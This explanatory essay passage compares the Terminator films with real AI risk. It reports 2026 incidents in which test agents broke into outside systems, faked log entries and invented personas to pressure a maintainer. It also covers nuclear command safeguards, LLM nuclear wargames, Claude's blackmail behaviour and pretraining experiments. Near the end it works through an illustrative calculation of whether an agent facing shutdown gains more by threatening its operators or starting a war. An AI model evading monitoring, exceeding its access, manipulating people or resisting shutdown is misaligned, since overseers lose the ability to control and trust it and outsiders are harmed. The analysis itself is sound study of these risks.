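OpenAI's agents met the third condition, acting before people could stop them, for long enough to do harm. They first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and OpenAI began stopping its tests eight days later. Once people acted, they were able to stop the agents, and OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to prevent the shutdown. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

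### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has restricted internet access across its research systems. Risky code must now run in a more isolated environment with two separate layers of network controls, so that one flaw alone shouldn't let an agent out. The company is also adding training examples that discourage unauthorised access, and preparing agents to resist messages from unverified sources.

The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. The change most relevant to the missed warnings is that OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, the responders knew that the alert was real and let the test run anyway. Under the new rule, they should have paused it if the system had ranked the alert as severe. The rule still depends on someone answering the page, and OpenAI is working on software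 to end a test if nobody does.

OpenAI also failed at first to find everything it needed to stop. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the research model and closely related models was shut down. On 29 July they found another version still running. OpenAI is now building tools that can find and halt tests across the whole company.

OpenAI has also expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and showed little concern that anyone might read their reasoning. The method will be less useful if later models stop writing down their plans.

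Monitoring also depends on accurate records. The agents looked for ways to fake the record of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts. The entries all appeared to be small tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true only if those logs are separate from the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

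Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The June decision supports this view, because the controls raised an alarm but people chose to continue.

### Other tests that reached real targets

Anthropic's agents, like OpenAI's, attacked outsiders during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. One case took place in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, after its first search had missed the relevant transcripts.

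The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in late July. It had deliberately given agents internet access for a hacking challenge and turned off their filters. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published in October, recreated the test as a simulation and found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning, on poor grounds, that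 its targets weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies produced similar results.

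## Nuclear command: the power Skynet was given

Unlike OpenAI's agents, Skynet didn't have to break into any systems, because people gave it the power to launch nuclear missiles without human approval. No public evidence shows that any country has given a machine this power. The Soviet Union came closest in the 1980s with a system for ordering retaliation if its leaders were killed, but officers in a bunker would still have made the final decision.

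### How an American launch order works

If missiles were launched at the United States, satellites would detect the heat of their engines first, and ground radars would pick them up some minutes later. The military checks whether the two kinds of sensor agree, because something that causes a false reading in a heat sensor is unlikely to cause one in a radar at the same time. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which features in the films, then judge whether the attack is real.

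The president joins a conference call with military commanders and advisers. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine off the coast can take less than 15. After officers check the warning, the president might have ten minutes or less to launch the land-based missiles before the attack reaches them. Planners call this launching on warning. The president could also wait, since submarines at sea would probably survive and could fire later.

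An aide carries a briefcase containing the attack options, and the president carries a card with codes that confirm who is giving the order. Advisers can object, but the president alone decides.

The Pentagon's command centre, or a backup, sends the order to the crews as a short coded message. The crews compare its codes with ones they keep in a locked safe. At a missile base, two officers turn their keys together, and normally a second pair in another underground control centre must do the same. A submarine launch also needs several people. Land-based missiles could launch within about five minutes of the president's order, and nobody could call them back.

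Software already takes part in much of nuclear command. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing early-warning systems as semi-automated. Computers also carry the messages and store the missiles' targets, but none of this lets a program start a launch. An AI that broke into the communications network would still need valid codes to forge an order, and several people would have to act on it. But a false report of an attack could lead to a launch without the AI having any codes, because a president who believed the report could give a genuine order.

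### Perimeter

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they could respond. Their answer was Perimeter, which went on duty in 1985. Its popular name, the Dead Hand, suggests a fully automatic doomsday machine. Soviet designers considered building one. But according to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems and later described Perimeter to American researchers, the system they built still needed people at two points:

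| Step | Who or what carried it out |
|---|---|
| Switch the system on during a crisis | The Soviet leadership |
| Detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil from light, shock waves and radiation | Sensors |
| Check whether the links to the military's General Staff still worked | Automatic equipment |
| Decide whether to launch, if there had been explosions and the links were dead | A few officers in a deep bunker |
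| Fly rockets across the country, broadcasting launch orders | Automatic equipment |
| Launch the surviving missiles | Largely automatic equipment |

Accounts differ on the details. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said that Perimeter was still on duty, but Russia hasn't publicly explained which parts of the current version need people.

Perimeter may have made a launch on a false warning less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to act on a warning he doubts. But once someone had switched the system on, losing contact with the commanders removed one of the barriers to an attack, whereas with most weapons it prevents one. If a broken cable caused the loss of contact, the explosion sensors and the officers had to prevent a launch.

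States may also see an advantage in automating retaliation. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which suggests that nuclear threats backed by automated systems can be more believable because people have less control over them.

### The 1983 false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a malfunction. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

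Petrov thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, not five. He also knew the satellite system was new and didn't trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, although it was too early for them to rule out an attack. He later said he had been only about half sure.

He was right to want more evidence than the alarm alone. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on any day is one in a million, only about 1% of the alarms will be real. If a second system is equally accurate and its errors are unrelated to the first's, an alarm from both is about 99% likely to be real.

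Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that people who call for a human in the loop have someone like Petrov in mind. A present-day language model might also flag five missiles as an odd way to start a nuclear war. Petrov, however, was free to disbelieve the satellite data, and he distrusted the satellites because of what he knew about the system rather than anything in the data itself.

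It isn't certain that Petrov prevented a war, because he could not have launched anything himself and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. He said that his colleagues were professional soldiers, trained to obey orders, and that a different officer might have reported an attack. Having a person in the loop made that night safer partly because Petrov was the officer on duty.

### What the nuclear powers have promised

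Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The exceptions are North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has any. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects the statements, which vary a good deal:

| State | Commitment |
|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions (reaffirmed in May 2026) |
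| Russia | Human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" (2026) |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, jointly with the US) |
| United Kingdom | Human political control "at all times" (2022) |
| France | Human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions (2022, with the US and UK) |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" (2026) |
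| Pakistan | Supports the principle and urges every nuclear state to endorse it |

The American commitment has some support in law. The defence act for the 2025 fiscal year makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. This principle concerns carrying out a decision, whereas the executive branch's promise also covers the information behind it. The act states a policy and not a ban. A bill that members of Congress introduced in 2023 would have gone further by prohibiting spending on systems that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the next defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force generally, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy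 and Oyer, 2026).

The Pentagon also has a directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Critics say it doesn't cover nuclear command. It deals with weapons that select and attack targets, not programs that interpret satellite data or draft options for the president.

In a non-binding statement in November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 President Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met in Shenzhen that November, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. His account,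 reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), doesn't mention nuclear weapons specifically. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

None of these promises includes a way to verify it. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether a launch program waits for a person. The nuclear powers also haven't agreed on definitions. Russia opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because it has no clear legal meaning. The complaint is fair, but it also leaves Russia free to decide what its own promise requires.

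*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes regular reports by military officials on the AI they use in nuclear operations, independent audits, and technical talks on automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. According to the Arms Control Association, the major nuclear states are not holding talks on how to put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice.

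### Language models in simulated crises

No government has proposed letting a language model decide on a launch. Researchers have given models that decision in simulations, partly because officials may come to rely on models for advice.

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced a move and secretly chose the one it would actually make. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and told only that model that the change was accidental.

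In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached or passed the level Payne labels tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets. Threats of a larger strike rank above this level and are included in the count, so the models may have fired nuclear weapons in fewer than 20 games. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its less extreme choices.

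Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from minor ones to surrender, and no model chose any of them during the tournament, even when losing badly. Opponents reduced their aggression after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of games with no deadline and in every game with one. Without a deadline, it looked almost too cautious and lost every game against the other models, but it escalated and won most games when waiting meant certain defeat. Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario it came with. Still, the result is a reason to test how models behave when they are about to lose their last chance to act, as an agent facing shutdown is.

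Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much more restraint with a different design. They gave eight models 151 scenarios, written by experts in international relations, as multiple-choice questions. They varied the country the model was advising and, in some versions, added sentences that raised the stakes. They asked every version five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers. About half of the scenarios concerned a crisis that might escalate. In these, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models made threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

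The two results conflict less than they seem to. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each. If each choice independently carried a 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. Differences in study design probably explain the rest of the gap. Payne's models faced an opponent that could keep escalating, and each game had a winner, while Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation with no reply from the other side.

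The models' inconsistency may matter more than their average aggression. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 mixed nuclear and non-nuclear answers on 42% of these questions. An official who asked it once couldn't tell that asking again might produce very different advice. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on these questions but also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency isn't a sign of safety.

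The answers also varied with the country the model was advising. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers for North Korea involved a nuclear threat or strike, compared with 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some countries' real policies rely on early nuclear threats.

Neither study compared the models with human players. Lamparth and colleagues (2024), whom Payne cites, did so earlier and found language models significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Fixed options can also distort the models' answers. When Jensen and colleagues allowed "none of the above" on a sample of questions, models often chose it in the arms-control scenarios, and every time they did, they proposed conditional cooperation.

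These games can reveal tendencies that an official should know about before asking a model for advice. They can't show how often a real crisis would end in nuclear war, because the models worked only from text and had no real sensors or weapons. The researchers also didn't threaten to shut any model down, so the results don't test Skynet's motive.

### Bad information and lost time

Many specialists think AI is more likely to contribute to a nuclear war by misleading people than by seizing the weapons. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, argues that the danger of automated launch authority is well understood and relatively easy to rule out. Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, worries more about AI in the intelligence and surveillance systems around nuclear command, where it could shape what leaders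 believe without their knowing it. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and many ordinary military systems feed information into them.

Errors could then spread from one system to another. The two-sensor rule, for instance, works because satellites and radars fail for different reasons. If the same AI model interpreted the data from both, one mistake could make each appear to confirm the other, and the 99% in the earlier example would no longer hold.

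People might not catch the mistake, because they tend to trust automated systems too much, especially under stress. Researchers call this automation bias. Keating cites reporting by the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* that personnel nominally overseeing an AI targeting system in Gaza often served as a "rubber stamp" for it, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

A case from spring 2026 came closer to a confrontation between nuclear powers. During the US war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about the manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which summarises a CNN investigation. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the resulting intelligence report said the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. One of CNN's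 sources said the report had "almost started a war". According to the Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and military aircraft were already in the air when the military found the error.

The chatbot met none of the three conditions for a Skynet-style catastrophe. It controlled nothing, had no known goal that conflicted with its user's, and wasn't trying to stay switched on. People made every decision that followed. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating there had always been bad intelligence officers, but AI makes it easier to be confident without seeing where the data came from. It isn't clear how close the two countries came to fighting, but a person found the mistake before the planned boarding went ahead.

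AI could also reduce the time available for finding mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, describes a panelist's argument that slowness can be useful in a crisis because diplomacy through human channels gives both sides room to hold back. Faster analysis could in principle give a president more time to think, but that time is lost if commanders come to expect a faster decision or each side fears that the other will act sooner.

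An AI that could find a country's hidden missile launchers or submarines would give that country more reason to fire its weapons early, for fear of losing them to a surprise attack. This would be true even if the AI had no access to any launch system.

### The case for a limited role

Few specialists want to keep AI out of nuclear forces altogether. The American scientists' report lists eight areas where it could be used, from simulating how warheads age to advising the president. The participants considered research fairly safe but advice on decisions potentially extremely dangerous. The report recommends starting with uses such as predicting when equipment will fail, helping to verify arms-control agreements and finding security flaws.

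The use of AI in early warning is harder to judge. Agahi suggests that AI could improve how warning systems process, verify and present information, and Shanahan accepts that better warning could make a crisis more stable. A system that had recognised sunlight on clouds in 1983 would have spared Petrov his decision. But real nuclear attacks are so rare that nobody has examples with which to train or test such a system. It would have to learn from simulations and false alarms, and a crisis might not resemble either.

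US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, favours using AI for more than maintenance. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, told senators in March 2025 that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", and that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. A commander could keep that promise and still have very little time to question the software's recommendations.

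Accounts differ on how far this has gone. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. The specialists who met in February 2026 said AI was already in some components. By September, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* warned that integration had begun without the necessary safeguards, and called for every nuclear state to review its systems for ways they could fail. The accounts may differ partly because they define AI or nuclear command differently. None of these sources reports that a state has given software the authority to launch.

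Nuclear command also has safeguards that other uses of AI could borrow. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) groups them into three kinds: codes that prove an order is genuine, limits on how much of the force any one part of the system can reach, and checks on the person giving the order. Commanders have good reason to adopt the first two, which protect their control against hackers and faulty AI. They often resist the third because it limits their power. The American system has strong codes but weak checks on the president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement.

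The American scientists' report warns of "function creep", in which a tool brought in for a safe job gradually takes on more sensitive ones. In *Terminator 2*, people trust Skynet with the missiles because the bombers have a perfect record. A real system could earn the same kind of trust by predicting equipment failures well for years, but people could learn almost nothing from that record about how it would interpret five unexpected missiles on a screen.

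## Where the films mislead and where they are right

The way people gradually come to trust Skynet is one of the most realistic parts of *Terminator 2*, but viewers are more likely to remember the robot assassins. Writers who worry about AI have argued for years about whether comparing it to these films helps the public understand the danger or just makes the danger look silly.

### Hatred or self-preservation

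In March 2021 the journalist Kelsey Piper said on the podcast *The Weeds* that AI risk doesn't look much like *Terminator*. She thought stories in which "the robots develop a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged serious work on the subject. In a 2018 interview, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn of extinction from AI, had also complained about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He said nobody on his side of the argument expected computers to develop a spontaneous desire to do harm.

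A pseudonymous blogger, skluug, quotes Piper and Yudkowsky and replies that Skynet doesn't hate people in the films. It attacks them because it sees them as a threat, which is close to what Piper and Yudkowsky fear. Matthew Yglesias agrees with skluug in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He points out that in the second film the operators really are a threat to Skynet, which can't achieve its goals if it's shut down.

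They are right about the plot. The critics may be thinking of *The Matrix*, as skluug suggests, in which a machine compares humanity to a plague. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is a better example of an instrumental motive than Skynet. It turns on the crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it expects would jeopardise the mission. HAL's motive is also closer to the models' behaviour in Palisade's maths test, which seemed to be driven more by unfinished work than by survival.

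The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make a different objection in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argue that people associate intelligence with a drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolution as primates. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, but AI systems never went through it, so their intelligence can "serve whatever goals we set for it".

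Machines did not evolve a survival instinct, and if their intelligence serves whatever goals people set, there is good reason not to expect every clever machine to want power. But such a machine will also serve an order to stay running, and ChaosGPT's user gave one for fun. Even without that order, an AI agent can avoid shutdown because it needs to keep running to finish another task, or because it imitates the survival instinct of the people who wrote its training text.

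OpenAI's agents spent several days in July 2026 attacking a company that nobody had told them to attack. This counts against what LeCun and Zador also wrote, that even in the worst case robots "will remain under our command".

### The awakening, the single machine and the sudden war

Skynet becomes self-aware at a particular minute, and the war begins soon afterwards. Real systems are more likely to become dangerous gradually. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would need to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown, and these abilities could develop at different times.

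The July breakout didn't meet the Safety Report's strict definition of loss of control. Gradual change gives people more chances to intervene than Skynet's operators had, but OpenAI's staff missed several chances before the breakout.

The films' single machine is also misleading. Vice's *Terminator Got the AI Takeover Wrong* contrasts fiction's "one monolithic sentient being" with real AI, which can be whatever its creators want. The agents in the July breakout had no central machine making decisions. RAND, an American research institute, has run a crisis exercise on a similar threat, in which participants had to advise the president on a cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure for unknown reasons. Officials can't stop such an attack by shutting down one machine.

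The harm also might not come as a sudden war. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argues that AI is less like nuclear war than nuclear winter, whose effects would spread through global systems in complex and uncertain ways. The computer scientist Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, imagines deliberate harm instead, from a hostile AI that hides its intentions while it gathers resources and influence. In either case, people might never get a clear signal that the crisis had begun.

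### The robots and the human victory

Yglesias quotes a BBC article that reassured readers that AI was still a long way from being able to control a body. He calls this a red herring, since Skynet does most of its killing with missiles and a computer can obviously fire a missile. Robots matter more as a possible replacement for the people who keep computers running.

In the films, the fight between humans and machines after the nuclear war is fairly even, and humanity wins. Skluug observes that there would be no film if people didn't stand a chance. The films also make little use of Skynet's supposed superintelligence, but an AI might not need it to win. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources, which could give them the advantage if they coordinated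 against humanity.

In the second film, the heroes try to prevent the war by destroying the company research that would lead to Skynet. Yglesias finds this naive because rival militaries would continue similar projects. He likes the third film for showing that the heroes only delayed the war. He also describes an American ban on advanced AI as unilateral disarmament. That is a fair objection to a ban by one country, but it doesn't rule out an agreement between rivals.

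### RAND's study of extinction

Skynet's war leaves survivors. In May 2025 RAND published a study of whether an AI could kill everyone. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

Vermeer, together with an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They considered whether an AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. Even a global catastrophe didn't count if it left some people alive.

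They examined three methods:

- **Nuclear war.** The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach them all. Even if an AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland either.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could revive the species. A combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached. But some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find and kill them too.
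- **Heating the planet.** Ordinary climate change would leave places where people could live, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide. A few hundred million tonnes could make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the weight of plastic people make each year, though an AI would have to organise the production without anyone stopping it.

The study is less reassuring than a summary such as "AI is unlikely to kill us all" suggests. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the researchers found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but they couldn't rule out extinction by pathogens. They called the use of greenhouse gases a "true extinction threat", although it was unclear how an AI would bring it about. They also noted that an attacker could combine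 methods. For example, a pathogen wouldn't have to kill as many people if nuclear strikes then hit the places where the survivors lived.

The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by these methods. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective and gain control of the necessary physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants. It would also have to get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to keep running without people to maintain it. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

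A catastrophe on the scale of Skynet's war requires less than extinction does. An AI trying to avoid shutdown doesn't need to aim for extinction or outlive humanity to destroy a city. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on these dangers, notes in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND's report treats two nuclear routes as serious risks: an AI deceiving the people who can authorise a launch, and an AI gaining unauthorised control of nuclear systems. RAND's researchers don't count either as an extinction threat because they think some people would survive the nuclear winter.

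The Observatory also objects that a more intelligent AI might use a method RAND didn't consider. That is possible, but allowing for unknown methods makes RAND's hypothesis almost impossible to test, because nobody can calculate their effects.

### Why war might be a poor way to survive

In the 1984 film, Reese mentions automated factories that build Skynet's machines. Without something like them, Skynet's plan would be very odd, because it provokes a nuclear attack on the country whose power stations and engineers keep it running.

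The research group AI Impacts argues that a present-day AI that killed everyone would also doom itself. Power stations need staff and spare parts. The specialised chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and making new ones depends on a few companies in different parts of the world. Much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the heads of experienced engineers. An AI could try to learn these jobs first, but people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture much more easily than one lying about its goals.

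An AI that depends on people might do better to threaten or deceive them than to kill them. The Observatory notes that people who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone in the territory they want. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and after which the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. The comparison has limits, since German troops had already been fighting there for four days and an AI might have no army. But an AI that controlled a power grid could threaten to cut off a city's electricity without soldiers.

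Concealment could work even better, because people have no reason to shut down a system they trust. Yampolskiy's patient AI would keep its electricity, repairs and human staff while it waited.

This reasoning assumes that the AI has time. Suppose an agent wants to run for as long as possible, and its operators are about to turn it off. With invented numbers, its options might look like this:

| Option | Result | Average extra running time |
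|---|---|---|
| Comply | Stops tonight | 0 weeks |
| Threaten the operators | 10% chance of five more years, otherwise stops tonight | 26 weeks |
| Start a war | Runs until its backup power fails | 3 weeks |

The threat is the best option here, but if its chance of success falls below about 1.2%, war becomes the better option. Hiding is no longer an option, because the operators have already decided to act. Skynet is in this position on 29 August. The example ignores any value the agent places on people's lives, which could rule out both the threat and the war.

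An agent might also have no interest in what happens after tonight. AI Impacts acknowledges that its argument applies only to AIs with long-term goals, and adds that other AIs would have less reason to seek control. That is true in general, but an agent ordered to stay running until the morning has a reason to resist shutdown tonight, even if it has no reason to care whether the power station has any staff next month.

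Dependence on people is also a weak safeguard against smaller disasters. An agent needs some people to maintain its power supply and hardware, but they may live far from the people it harms. If an agent running in a data centre in one country controlled another country's grid, a deadly blackout there might not affect the agent. An agent with every reason to keep people alive could still cause a catastrophe by misjudging how a threat would turn out.

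### How long AI will need people

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July breakout, has proposed watching for the point at which AI no longer depends on people. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a population of AIs that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans, which she considers plausible within five to ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), she puts the chance of this happening within ten years at more than half. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% even within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks it may never happen.

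Much of the disagreement between Cotra and Lee is about robots. Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, and Cotra thinks they are held back mainly by their control software. If so, better AI could make existing designs much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. Human hands have a fine sense of touch and heal when cut, and a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week isn't much use in a remote mine. He also cites sidewalk delivery robots, which worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere when he wrote about them six years earlier, but still haven't done so.

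Cotra guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. She thinks researchers should work out the number properly and track it, because the danger could increase long before it reaches zero. If AI needed only a few thousand people, it might be able to coerce them or find enough willing helpers. Lee doubts that the number could fall that low while AI still needed people at all, because the remaining jobs, such as working at a mine in Chile or climbing a telephone pole, would be scattered across the world.

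An AI could become harder to switch off well before it could operate without people. Anthropic reports that small models may be only months away from being able to copy themselves onto household devices such as Android TVs and smart ovens. Such a model could run without a data centre but would still depend on people to keep the electricity on.

### Does the story distract people?

LeCun and Zador also argue that worrying about the Terminator scenario distracts people from more likely harms, including AI weapons, lost jobs and growing inequality. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this kind of claim with three online experiments in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw different portrayals of AI's risks, some of them apocalyptic.

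People who saw the apocalyptic warnings remained highly concerned about present problems. In a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes writes that participants consistently put bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of "sci-fi doom". The University of Zurich quotes Gilardi as saying the public debate shouldn't be "either-or".

This is strong evidence against the idea that a frightening story about the future makes people stop caring about the present. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a legislature has limited days in session and a research funder has a limited budget. Attention to one danger could still take time or money away from another, even if voters care about both.

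The experiments also don't show that such stories persuade anyone to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise the public in a lasting way. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found more concern when the messages were about closer harms, such as those to jobs, relationships and mental health.

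That is a problem for skluug, who thinks campaigners should make use of the films' popularity. The supporting example is asteroid defence. The philosopher Toby Ord has described how *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out around the time efforts to track asteroids gained political support. But astronomers had also recently watched a comet hit Jupiter, so it is hard to know how much the films contributed. Yglesias isn't sure that raising public awareness matters much.

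### Stories as training data

The films could also affect AI directly, because language models learn from text that includes stories about machines that refuse to be switched off. In 2026 Anthropic said the original source of Claude's blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", as quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic added that the further training it gave Claude at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

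Kutasov and colleagues think Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way such stories usually go. One experiment supports this. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the instructions gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". The new name seems to have weakened the link to the character Anthropic had trained, so that the model drew on what it had read about other AIs.

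Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misconduct even though they weren't about blackmail or the other behaviours tested, which shows that fiction can improve a model's behaviour. This doesn't prove that other fiction caused the misconduct, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the cause more directly in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four small language models from scratch, varying the material about AI in the training text. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines such as HAL. For the other two, they added millions of invented documents to the ordinary text, about AIs behaving badly for one model and behaving well for the other. These documents made up about 1% of the total.

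Each test question described a situation and offered a good and a bad action. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not the second. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action:

| What the model read about AI | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
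| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The results for the well-behaved AIs are impressive, especially on questions that the documents didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Bad examples made no difference on the second set of questions, and on the first they raised the rate only to 51%, about what a model would score by guessing.

Removing most discussion of AI reduced bad choices on both sets, which suggests that ordinary web text has some harmful effect. But the filter removed news and research about AI as well as fiction, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from films like *The Terminator*. Some of it could come from writing about the dangers of AI.

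Companies train their models further before releasing them, and Tice and colleagues did a simple version of this. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose initial training included text about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. The model whose initial training included text about badly behaved AIs also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. But when they added the bad examples only towards the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted.

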